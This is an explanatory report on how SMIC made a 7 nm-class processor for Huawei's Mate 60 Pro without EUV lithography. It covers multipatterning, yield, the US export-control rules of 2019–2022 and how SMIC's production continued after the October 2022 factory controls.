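# SMIC's 7 nm chip for the Huawei Mate 60 Pro and what it showed about the 2022 US controls on chip factories

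## Background: the phone, the companies and how small chip features are printed

The Chinese company Huawei began selling a new smartphone, the Mate 60 Pro, on 29 August 2023. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic devices apart to study them, opened one with Bloomberg News and found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S. *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, places the chip in the 7-nanometre (7 nm) class. This surprised many in Washington, because the US government had written rules in October 2022 to keep Chinese factories from making processors anywhere near that advanced.

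### The companies

Huawei makes telecommunications equipment and smartphones. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs its Kirin chips for phones, Kunpeng chips for servers and Ascend chips for artificial intelligence (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). HiSilicon has no factories, so it depends on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs.

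For years that foundry was Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest. In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, and TSMC made the processors for both. After US sanctions stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, Huawei turned to Shanghai-based Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). SMIC is China's most advanced foundry for logic chips, the chips that compute rather than store data.

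All of these foundries depend on ASML, a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only maker of the newer extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, but it has competitors in the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, notably Nikon of Japan.

### What "7 nm" means

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology, called a technology node, with a length such as 14 nm or 7 nm. The journalist Samuel K. Moore writes in *The Node Is Nonsense* that this number once matched two dimensions, which were about equal for decades: the gate length, which is the distance over which a transistor switches current on and off, and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, so a transistor needed roughly half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and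 twice as many fitted on the same silicon.

In the mid-1990s chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than wires. Chips of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. In 2011 Intel introduced its 22 nm node with a new kind of transistor, the FinFET, in which current runs through a thin upright fin of silicon. The gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide, so none of these dimensions was 22 nm. A 7 nm transistor has a gate about 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*. Philip Wong, TSMC's vice president of research, told a conference in 2019 that node numbers had become like car model numbers, as reported in AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Keynote Day 2*.

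Engineers compare two processes by measuring their pitches. The contacted gate pitch is the minimum distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the minimum distance from one wire to the next. Multiplying the two pitches gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can occupy.

By this measure, two processes with the same name can differ considerably. *A 7nm FinFET technology featuring EUV patterning* (Xie, Montanini and colleagues, 2016) presented a research process with a gate pitch of 44 or 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm. The 7 nm process that TSMC took into production two years later has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a metal pitch of 40 nm, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*. Multiplying the two pitches gives 1,728 square nanometres for the research process (using the 48 nm gate pitch) and 2,280 for TSMC's, so the minimum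 transistor area in TSMC's process is about a third larger. Processes with different names can also be similar. TSMC's 7 nm is in many ways comparable to what Intel called 10 nm, and Intel (2021) later introduced a naming scheme in which an improved version of its 10 nm process became "Intel 7".

Transistor density varies even within one process. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits of equal height that fit together in rows. TSMC's 7 nm process offers a 240 nm high cell that fits about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, and a faster 300 nm high cell that fits about 65 million. Analysts call a chip "7 nm-class" when its pitches and density are roughly in this range. SMIC calls the process behind the Kirin 9000S "N+2", a name that doesn't specify a length.

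### How one exposure prints a pattern

Chipmakers build a chip layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. To pattern a layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at four times its final size, and lenses shrink the image onto the resist. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints another copy beside the first, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching step cuts into the material that the resist no longer covers. This leaves one layer of fins, gates or wires.

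A formula called the Rayleigh criterion determines how fine a pattern one exposure can print. For a row of parallel lines it reads:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is the width of one line when the lines and gaps are equally wide. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process that affects sharpness, and ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives its physical limit as 0.25.

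The most advanced DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. As long as there is air between the lens and the wafer, NA cannot exceed 1, which means that the half-pitch cannot fall below about 48 nm. In 2003 ASML developed immersion lithography, which fills that gap with water. The water allows an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The limit then becomes:

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

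Factories work slightly above this limit. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* specifies a half-pitch of 38 nm in production for an immersion scanner aimed at advanced nodes, or 40 nm with a less specialised form of illumination. A half-pitch of 38 nm corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes two techniques needed to get this close to the limit: the scanner sends light through the mask at carefully chosen angles, and software distorts the shapes on the mask so that the blurred image comes out right. The finest pitch a single DUV exposure can print is therefore about 76 nm, twice the half-pitch.

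That number has hardly changed since 2007. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) describes a scanner with an NA of 1.35 and a demonstrated resolution of 36.5 nm. Overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner aligns one printed layer with another, improved much more. The 2007 machine achieved 4.6 nm. The NXT:1980Di achieves 1.6 nm when the same machine prints both layers and 2.5 nm when different machines do. Better overlay makes it far more practical to build one layer from several exposures, although it doesn't make any single exposure sharper.

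### Multipatterning

The wires in TSMC's 7 nm process are 40 nm apart and the fins 30 nm apart, both far below 76 nm. Chipmakers achieve these smaller spacings with multipatterning, a family of methods that use several exposures, or extra deposition and etching steps, to make a single layer.

The most direct method is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). Designers split the pattern between two masks, each carrying every second line at a pitch of 76 nm. The factory prints the first mask and etches its lines into a hard film on the wafer. It then applies fresh resist, prints the second mask shifted by 38 nm, and etches again, leaving lines at a pitch of 38 nm. Some chipmakers add a third exposure and etch for difficult layers.

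LELE needs two masks and two exposures, and its accuracy depends on overlay, which is how well the second exposure lines up with the first. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 19 nm wide, but the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side. The gaps then alternate between 16 nm and 22 nm. Uneven gaps change the electrical behaviour of neighbouring wires, and a larger error makes the wires touch. Michael Lercel of ASML pointed out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* that two exposures reach a 38 nm pitch only for plain parallel lines, and that any other shape needs more exposures.

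Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets to the same pitch without relying on a second exposure to place the lines. Again starting from 76 nm, it works as follows:

1. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 76 nm and trims each to a width of 19 nm.
2. It deposits a film 19 nm thick over everything, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. It etches the film from above until only the material on the sides remains. Each mandrel now has a thin wall, called a spacer, on its left and another on its right.
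4. It dissolves the mandrels. Two spacers remain for every line that the scanner printed, so the pitch is 38 nm.
5. It uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

The spacing now depends on the width of the mandrels and the thickness of the film, which factories can control more tightly than the alignment of two exposures. But if the mandrels come out 22 nm wide instead of 19, the gaps alternate between 22 nm and 16 nm, as in the LELE example. Engineers call this pitch walking. SADP also produces long, unbroken lines, while a circuit needs lines that stop and start. Abercrombie, an engineer at the design-software company Mentor Graphics, explains that the process therefore needs a second mask to block out the unwanted parts. The scanner has to align this mask with lines much finer than any it can print itself.

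Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the spacer sequence twice. The spacers from the first round, 38 nm apart, serve as mandrels for the second, which leaves lines 19 nm apart. The scanner still prints the lines only once, but the final spacing now depends on the mandrel width and two film thicknesses, and errors in any of them carry through to the final pattern. The cuts also become harder, because they are printed features too, and when they crowd together the factory has to spread them over several masks. At the 7 nm node, a wiring layer made with SAQP could need three DUV exposures, one for the lines and two for the cuts.

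These extra steps add up over a whole chip. A 28 nm chip has 40 to 50 mask layers and a 14 nm or 10 nm chip about 60, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Patterning Problems Pile Up*, and the industry expected 80 or more at 7 nm. Each additional exposure takes scanner time, so a factory with a fixed number of scanners produces fewer wafers a month. *Holistic overlay control for multi-patterning process layers* (Verstappen, Mos and colleagues, 2016) found that multipatterning at 10 nm and 7 nm left extremely little room for alignment (overlay) error, and that the measurement work grew exponentially with the number of split layers.

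### Yield and defect density

Each added step can also ruin a chip. Yield is the share of chips on a finished wafer that work and meet their specification. A factory pays to process the whole wafer whether or not its chips work, so a low yield raises the cost of each good chip. A low yield alone does not stop a company from making and selling chips, so a working chip on sale is weak evidence about yield.

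Defect density, often written D0, is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. It describes the process, while yield also depends on the chip being made. Of two chips made with the same process, the larger is more likely to have a defect, so its yield will be lower. This trade-off is severe enough at advanced nodes that IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), a forecast by an international group of industry and academic engineers, treats packages of several small chips as a possible alternative to one large chip. For the same reason, a foundry having trouble with a new process will usually find a phone processor easier to make than a large AI chip.

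### EUV, and the 7 nm process that did without it

EUV lithography shortens the wavelength in the formula to 13.5 nm, about one fourteenth of the DUV wavelength. Standard EUV machines have a lower NA than DUV machines, 0.33 against 1.35, but the shorter wavelength more than makes up for it. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nm, which means a pitch of 26 nm in one exposure. One EUV exposure can therefore replace the three DUV exposures in an SAQP wiring layer. It prints the lines and their ends together, so there are no separate cuts to misalign.

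The EUV machine was very hard to build. Most materials absorb EUV light, so ASML had to replace lenses with mirrors and enclose the light path in a vacuum, and it spent more than €6 billion on research over 17 years. Chipmakers that own EUV machines use them for the most intricate layers and print the rest with DUV. China has no EUV machines because the Dutch government has not licensed ASML to ship them there.

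When the industry first reached 7 nm, however, EUV was not ready. TSMC reported in 2015 that it was developing its 7 nm process with immersion lithography, and in 2016 it said it would introduce EUV at 5 nm to reduce the number of multipatterning steps. Its 7 nm process entered mass production in April 2018 using only DUV. WikiChip Fuse gives the pitch and patterning method for each layer. The last column of the table below multiplies the pitch by two for SADP and by four for SAQP to show the pitch the scanner itself had to print.

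| Layer in TSMC's first 7 nm process | Pitch | Method | Pitch the scanner prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30 nm | SAQP | 120 nm |
| Gates | 57 nm | SADP | 114 nm |
| Five lowest wiring layers | 40 nm | SADP | 80 nm |
| Next five wiring layers | 76 nm | Single exposure | 76 nm |
| Upper wiring layers | 124 nm and 720 nm | Single exposure | 124 nm and 720 nm |

The scanner never has to print anything finer than 76 nm, because TSMC fitted the process to the tool. It stopped shrinking the wires at 40 nm so that SADP would be enough, whereas Xie and colleagues, who had EUV, could go to 36 nm. This made the chips somewhat less dense, but the process was a commercial success. By July 2020 TSMC had made a billion working chips on its 7 nm technology, for well over 100 products, according to its *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020). The first version with EUV, called N7+, entered volume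 production only in the second quarter of 2019. TSMC (2019) reported that N7+ was 15% to 20% denser than the original, with similar yields.

By October 2022, when the US government issued its rules on Chinese chip factories, companies had spent four years selling 7 nm chips made without EUV. Huawei was one of them, since HiSilicon's Kirin 980 was among the first products of TSMC's process. Before the Mate 60 Pro existed, Abt of TechInsights wrote in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, an article about an earlier SMIC chip, that 7 nm features were possible with DUV tools but added a lot of complexity.

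Having the right scanners did not guarantee that another foundry could repeat TSMC's success. TSMC had years of experience at the leading edge and could buy whatever equipment it wanted. GlobalFoundries, another large contract manufacturer, could also buy EUV machines, but it abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018. In 2020, Moore counted only Intel, Samsung and TSMC as still pursuing the most advanced logic nodes.

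## 2019 to September 2022: Huawei is cut off and SMIC reaches 7 nm before the factory controls

US export rules issued between May 2019 and August 2020 cut Huawei off from TSMC and most other sources of advanced chips. In December 2020 the US government also restricted what SMIC, the obvious replacement for TSMC, could buy. SMIC could still buy nearly all the equipment for a 7 nm process, and by July 2022 it was selling 7 nm chips.

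### How Huawei lost TSMC

The first rule took effect on 16 May 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation anything that US export rules cover. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) bases the listing on a US indictment of Huawei on 13 counts, including violations of the sanctions on Iran. BIS also listed 68 of Huawei's non-US affiliates, including HiSilicon, and adopted a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse a licence.

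The listing did not restrict TSMC, which made HiSilicon's chips in Taiwan. The rules at the time also did not cover the many chips that the American companies Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx made outside the United States, and CSIS found that these companies kept selling them to Huawei. HiSilicon used American software to design substitutes for American chips, and foreign foundries made them with American equipment. Industry sources told CSIS that US suppliers were losing sales because of these substitutes, not as a direct result of the listing.

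In May 2020 BIS responded by changing the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* says the change covered chip designs that Huawei or HiSilicon produced with certain US software. It also covered chips that a foundry made to a Huawei design on certain US equipment, if the foundry knew they were going to Huawei. TSMC used such equipment, so it now needed a licence to supply Huawei with those chips.

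BIS gave foundries 120 days to deliver Huawei chips that were already in production on 15 May 2020. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders that month and said it would ship nothing to the company after mid-September, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer.

Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed until August 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted those sales too. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) required sellers to get a licence whenever Huawei was the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, no matter who had designed the chip. BIS also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates and ended a temporary licence that had allowed some dealings with the company since 2019.

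On paper, the same rules kept SMIC from taking TSMC's place. SMIC's factories also used US equipment, and the May 2020 rule covered transfers within China, so SMIC needed a licence to make a HiSilicon chip. TSMC complied publicly and at once, but BIS had few ways to check what SMIC was making in Shanghai. In March 2022 the bureau had nine export control officers abroad, two of them in China, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from Rubio and McCaul (2022), two Republican members of Congress.

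Huawei had stockpiled about two years' supply of chips, which delayed the damage. Its revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. Part of the drop in phone sales reflects the sale of Honor, a brand that took most of Huawei's consumer phone business with it, so the figures overstate how far demand for Huawei's own phones had fallen. But Huawei sold Honor to save its remaining chips for network equipment and premium phones. Huawei could also no longer get 5G chips, which is why its 5G phone attracted so much attention in August 2023.

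### SMIC's listing and the words "uniquely required"

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on 18 December 2020. It cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies support the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military suppliers. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) named 77 organisations and set a presumption of denial for licences to supply any item to 60 of them.

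SMIC and its affiliates faced a milder licensing standard. BIS would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to produce chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology, and would consider everything else case by case.

BIS did not define "uniquely required". The law firm Orrick tried to work out its meaning in *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021). US export rules already defined "required" technology as the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a specified performance. Orrick's example is a car that can travel at 300 miles per hour. The car needs tires and fuel, but only the engine is "required" in this sense, even though it can also run at lower speeds. Adding "uniquely" narrows the meaning, so that the engine would qualify only if it ran at that speed and no other.

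By that reading, a machine that works at both 7 nm and 14 nm is not subject to the presumption of denial. A senior BIS official told industry representatives this, according to Orrick, but gave the opposite answer on another occasion.

The ambiguity mattered because nearly all the equipment in a 7 nm factory also works at older nodes. Multipatterning relies on machines that deposit films and etch them away, which every chip factory has. A 7 nm line needs more of these machines for each wafer and tighter control over them, but it needs few types of machine that a 14 nm line doesn't have. Industry sources told CSIS that chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between these nodes.

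Within three days, Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, and Marco Rubio, then a senator, warned in a letter that very few tools were unique to one chip size (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2020). They attributed to TSMC a figure of nearly 95% tool reuse for chips below 10 nm. Neither figure comes from an itemised count of machines, but the two agree closely and fit what TSMC had done with its own DUV scanners. SMIC said the listing would have no material adverse effect on its short-term operations.

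McCaul and Rubio asked the Commerce Department to set the threshold at 16 nm, replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing", and apply a foreign direct product rule to SMIC like the one for Huawei. Taiwan News reported that the department said it was prepared to amend the listing, but in March 2022 the two were still asking for the same changes.

The third request was at least as important as the wording, because stricter wording alone would not have stopped SMIC from buying some equipment made abroad. According to CSIS, the SMIC listing covered only items of US origin. American toolmakers build much of their equipment in Singapore and Malaysia, and they did not need a licence for some of it. The listing also did not stop foreign companies from selling to SMIC. In March 2021 ASML announced that it had extended an agreement to sell DUV machines to SMIC through the end of that year,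 according to another letter from Rubio and McCaul, reprinted by Florida Daily.

### What BIS licensed

In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on the licences that BIS had granted. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2021), that BIS had approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers to SMIC, and 113 worth $61 billion for suppliers to Huawei. The figures ran from 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021), so SMIC's listing took effect almost six weeks into the period. BIS approved about 90% of the applications for SMIC and about 70% of those for Huawei. It denied fewer than 1% of the SMIC applications and presumably returned the rest without a decision.

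These sums are licence values, not sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected at the time that the release was "an arbitrary snapshot in time" (Bloomberg, 2021). Its *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) explains that a licence generally lasts four years, that its value is the exporter's estimate for the whole term, and that exporters leave many licences partly unused. Spread evenly over four years, $42 billion would be about $10 billion a year at most. The total also doesn't show how much of the equipment was for SMIC's advanced lines. The approval rate is better evidence of how little the standard restricted, although exporters tend to apply for licences they expect to get.

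CSIS blames the standard rather than the officials who applied it, because exporters truthfully wrote that their tools also served older nodes, and officials applied it as written. McCaul (2024), in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*, puts more of the blame on the officials and argues that BIS had probably approved enough licences for SMIC to stockpile everything it needed.

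Later practice suggests that the text was only part of the explanation. Industry sources told CSIS that after August 2021 BIS denied nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced factories. The published standard, "case by case" review, had not changed. It had always allowed BIS to refuse, but for the first eight months BIS mostly chose not to. The tightening was hard to see from outside. When Rubio and McCaul wrote again in March 2022, they still cited the denial rate of under 1%, which came from data that ended in April 2021. They also pointed out that SMIC's sales had grown by 39% in 2021.

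### The Dutch refusal to license EUV

EUV was the only important technology that the SMIC listing clearly covered, but keeping the machines out of China depended on the Dutch government. ASML needed a Dutch export licence to ship them because EUV was on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries.

CSIS's industry sources recalled that ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China, and that SMIC planned to develop an EUV process with European laboratories, including the research centre IMEC. US officials persuaded the Dutch government to withhold the export licence. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, dates their successful lobbying to 2018, while CSIS cites reports of an informal agreement in early 2020. The Dutch defence ministry strongly supported limits on EUV exports to China.

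The refusal to let SMIC have EUV machines had the clearest effect of any measure before October 2022 on what the company could make. No large chipmaker outside China has mass-produced 5 nm chips without EUV, so the refusal seriously hindered SMIC's progress beyond 7 nm. SMIC could still make 7 nm chips, but production was harder and more expensive.

### SN1 and SN2

SMIC did its advanced work at SN1 and SN2, two factories on one site in Shanghai. It announced both in 2017. SN1 makes 14 nm chips, which SMIC first offered commercially in 2019. The factory could process 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 and 6,000 in June 2020. SMIC claimed a capacity of 15,000 by the end of 2020 and aimed for 35,000 by the end of 2022.

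SN2 is where SMIC develops its newest processes and where it began 7 nm production. In June 2020 Guolian Securities, a Chinese investment firm, reported that SMIC planned a capacity of 35,000 wafers a month there too, without giving a date. According to one Chinese analyst, SMIC still intended in September 2022 to make 5 nm chips at SN2 eventually.

The 14 nm expansion gave SMIC most of what it needed for 7 nm, because it could use the same machines for both processes, although they would finish fewer wafers a month at 7 nm. If SMIC's claim is right, SN1 already had equipment with a capacity of 15,000 wafers a month by the time BIS listed SMIC. Even the stricter rule that McCaul and Rubio wanted would have come too late to keep those machines out of China, but it could have slowed later expansion if it had also covered foreign-made equipment.

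### The MinerVa chip

The first SMIC 7 nm chip to become public was made for a bitcoin miner, a machine that repeats one calculation to compete for newly issued bitcoins. A company called MinerVa sold the chip, and TechInsights bought it on the open market and analysed it. SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* brought the finding to a wider audience on 20 July 2022. SMIC had not announced the chip, and SemiAnalysis suspected that SMIC feared a reaction from the US government.

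MinerVa said that the chip had been in production since July 2021, and it posted product information on its website that September. Only the company's statement supports the July 2021 date, but TechInsights' analysis of the chip established that SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022.

SMIC calls the process N+1. (SemiAnalysis labelled it N+2, but TechInsights and CSIS identify it as N+1.) Clarke summarises the measurements in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*. The height of its standard cells put N+1 in the same group as the 7 nm processes of TSMC, Samsung and Intel. But its gates, fins and wires were farther apart than in TSMC's N7+ and Intel's 10 nm process, so fewer transistors fitted in the same area. The public documents did not give the pitch of the lowest wiring layer, one of the main numbers for comparing processes.

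TechInsights also found many similarities to TSMC's 7 nm process, and SemiAnalysis wrote that the first images suggested a close copy. By TechInsights' count, SMIC had gone from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, while TSMC took three years to get there from 16 nm and Samsung took five from 14 nm. SMIC had the advantage of coming after others had shown that the approach worked.

A mining chip is easier to make on a new process than a phone processor, mainly because it contains little dense memory. A phone processor needs large blocks of static random-access memory (SRAM) to hold the data it is working on. Designers pack SRAM cells as tightly as the process allows, and a cell works only if its transistors match closely, so small variations across the wafer cause problems in SRAM before they do in ordinary logic. A mining chip repeats the same simple circuit many times and, in TechInsights' judgement,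 tolerates more variation.

The MinerVa chip's small size, 19.3 square millimetres, also helped. An average of one chip-killing defect per square centimetre would be poor for a mature process. If defects fell at random at that rate, about 82% of chips this small would have none, compared with about 37% of chips measuring 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a high-end phone processor.

The find also revealed very little about production volume. Each miner contained 360 of the chips, on three boards of 120. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 3,500, enough for nearly ten miners if every chip works. A hundred wafers a month, a tiny fraction of SN1's capacity, could therefore supply almost a thousand miners.

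Analysts' guesses about how many 7 nm chips SMIC could make varied widely. Abt of TechInsights expected capacity to be very limited because the process is so hard without EUV. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could reach very large volumes over time, since almost all of its 14 nm equipment would also work at 7 nm.

SemiAnalysis described the Commerce Department's policy as a limit on any equipment usable beyond 14 nm, and took the chip as proof that the department had failed to enforce it. The December 2020 standard was much narrower. Abt was more cautious about what the chip showed. A teardown reveals structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the machines that made them, so it could not show whether anyone had broken a rule. Abt added that SMIC had been working on 7 nm for years, so much of the effort came before the sanctions.

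Even so, US officials could firmly conclude from the MinerVa chip that SMIC had got past the 10 nm threshold in the US licensing standard without EUV. It was less clear how soon SMIC could make a phone processor. CSIS later judged that SMIC already had the equipment for more complex 7 nm chips in 2021 and mainly lacked practice in running the process reliably at scale. SMIC had been working on the successor process, N+2, since at least early 2020. The US government issued its new controls on Chinese chip factories on 7 October 2022, eleven weeks after the MinerVa chip became news.

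## October 2022 to August 2023: what the factory controls forbade and how 7 nm production continued

On 7 October 2022 BIS put controls on every advanced chip factory in China. Its earlier rules had targeted companies by name. American suppliers now needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to equip or service the lines where SMIC made 14 nm and 7 nm chips. SMIC kept both processes running, and within a year it had moved from making mining chips to making a phone processor. It already owned nearly all the machines it needed, and until the summer of 2023 it could buy most other equipment, except EUV machines, in Japan and the Netherlands.

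### What the rule forbade

The main provision for factories is section 744.23 of the US export regulations. It is an end-use control, which forbids an export because of what the buyer will do with it. The text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires a licence for any item under US export rules if the exporter knows that it will help develop or produce chips at an advanced factory in China. "Any item" includes old machines, spare parts and materials. A factory counts as advanced if it makes logic chips at "16/14 nanometers or less" or with non-planar transistors. (Factories also count if they make DRAM memory at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more.)

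SMIC could not escape the rule by renaming a process, because node names are only labels and the rule's term "non-planar" describes the transistor's structure. SMIC uses FinFETs at both 14 nm and 7 nm, and a FinFET is non-planar because its fin stands up from the surface of the silicon. The threshold described SMIC's advanced lines accurately, but it was difficult to apply to particular shipments.

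Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also requires a licence from exporters who don't know what a factory makes, but only for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

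| What the exporter knows | Does section 744.23 require a licence? |
|---|---|
| The factory makes chips beyond one of the thresholds | Yes, for any item under US export rules |
| The item is going to a chip factory in China, but the exporter doesn't know what the factory makes | Yes, for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology |
| The factory makes only less advanced chips | No |

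SMIC's factories for older chips fell in the last row. American exporters still needed a licence to supply them because SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, but BIS judged most applications under that listing case by case, while section 744.23 set a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), published three weeks after the rule, treat each building as a separate facility. If a company runs a 14 nm line in a building, the rule covers everything else there too, including any 28 nm line. It doesn't cover a 28 nm line in the building next door, although exporters must take care that their goods go to the right building. In a summary on JD Supra, a law firm predicted that suppliers would struggle to find out which building would use their products.

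The rule also created a list-based control, which restricts exports of an item based on its specification, whoever the buyer is. The new class, 3B090, covered eleven kinds of deposition equipment, most of which lay down thin layers of cobalt, tungsten or ruthenium for the contacts and wires that connect transistors. One entry covered machines that fill gaps with cobalt or tungsten and leave no void larger than 3 nm. Exporters needed a licence to send these machines, or parts specially designed for them, to any factory in China. The class did not include scanners or etching machines.

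Section 744.6 restricted "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, US companies with their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They needed a licence to ship equipment to an advanced Chinese factory, or to service it there, even if US export rules did not otherwise cover the equipment. An American engineer working for a Dutch toolmaker, for instance, had to stop servicing its machines at SMIC's advanced lines, but a Dutch colleague could take over. The FAQs limited the restriction to people who authorise shipments, make deliveries or service machines, so it did not cover clerical staff.

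BIS expected few licence applications under the factory provisions. It estimated 25 more applications a year under the end-use control and 50 under class 3B090, compared with 1,600 under the same rule's controls on advanced computing chips. It probably assumed that most suppliers would give up these sales rather than apply for licences they were unlikely to get.

The rule had much less effect on equipment made outside the United States. BIS wrote new foreign direct product rules, but they covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, and neither SMIC nor Huawei was among the 28. Sheehan pointed out that month that the ban on chipmaking tools lacked this extraterritorial reach. A Japanese company could generally keep selling Japanese machines to SMIC's 7 nm line if it used no Americans for the work.

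### The aim: to push production back

BIS said the rule was meant to limit China's ability to obtain the means of making chips for uses contrary to US interests. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published in October 2022, concluded that the US government was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm line out of business, whereas earlier policy had only tried to keep China about two technology generations behind. It noted that most Chinese factories lost access only to advanced American equipment, while SMIC's 14 nm factory lost access to older equipment too. Withholding old machines, spare parts and repairs from a working factory makes sense mainly as a way to shut it down.

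Analysts had good reasons to expect the controls to hurt SMIC. Leading American toolmakers stopped servicing equipment at Chinese factories, and many of the machines need maintenance every couple of days, according to Sheehan. He expected a "truly devastating" effect on China's ability to make advanced chips within one to three years. CSIS thought the factories might have to slow or halt production. Both warned that Chinese companies had been stockpiling equipment, and CSIS wrote that the full consequences were not yet clear.

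According to a June 2023 DigiTimes Asia report cited by CSIS, SMIC was still offering 14 nm production and delivering to customers eight months after the controls began. It had announced in February that it would expand capacity faster despite weak demand.

The memory maker YMTC faced stricter controls than SMIC. In December 2022 BIS added it to the Entity List with a presumption of denial for everything under US export rules, at both old and new factories. YMTC had to abandon plans for a 232-layer flash memory chip, at least temporarily. But by the autumn of 2023, newspapers reported that subsidies, equipment it already owned, Dutch and Japanese machines and better Chinese tools had given YMTC the confidence to restart advanced production. The comparison suggests that the looser treatment of SMIC's older factories helped SMIC, but also that a full American ban might only have delayed it.

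### The machines SMIC already had

Before October 2022, SMIC had already bought most of its 7 nm equipment for its 14 nm expansion and was selling 7 nm mining chips. An export control stops new shipments but does not remove machines already installed. If SMIC mainly lacked practice, as CSIS judged, it could gain that practice by running the line. The October rule could hinder this only by cutting off parts, maintenance and expert help for the machines.

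Anonymous industry sources told CSIS how SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers got around the U.S. controls. Before October 2022, some American equipment and parts had reached China through partner companies based elsewhere, which did not always need a licence. After the rule took effect, South Korean companies sold spare parts and subsystems, and trained Chinese staff to maintain equipment and run factories. Two sources said South Korean firms were instrumental in keeping American equipment in China supplied and serviced. SMIC also received significant technical advice from abroad before and after the rule, but afterwards only from people who were not U.S. persons.

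Several sources gave similar accounts, which makes the general picture credible. But some of them may have worked for American companies that were losing sales to these competitors, and none gave a figure for the trade. The size of SMIC's own stock of spare parts is also uncertain, and CSIS says only that a large stockpile is possible.

There is better evidence that Chinese companies had been buying more machines than they immediately needed. Equipment makers routinely called their Chinese orders "non-market demand", meaning that customers were buying for strategic reasons rather than for profit. The orders were so large that chipmakers outside China complained of late deliveries. Licences that BIS had already issued for equipment in the new deposition class also stayed valid until they expired, unless BIS suspended or revoked them.

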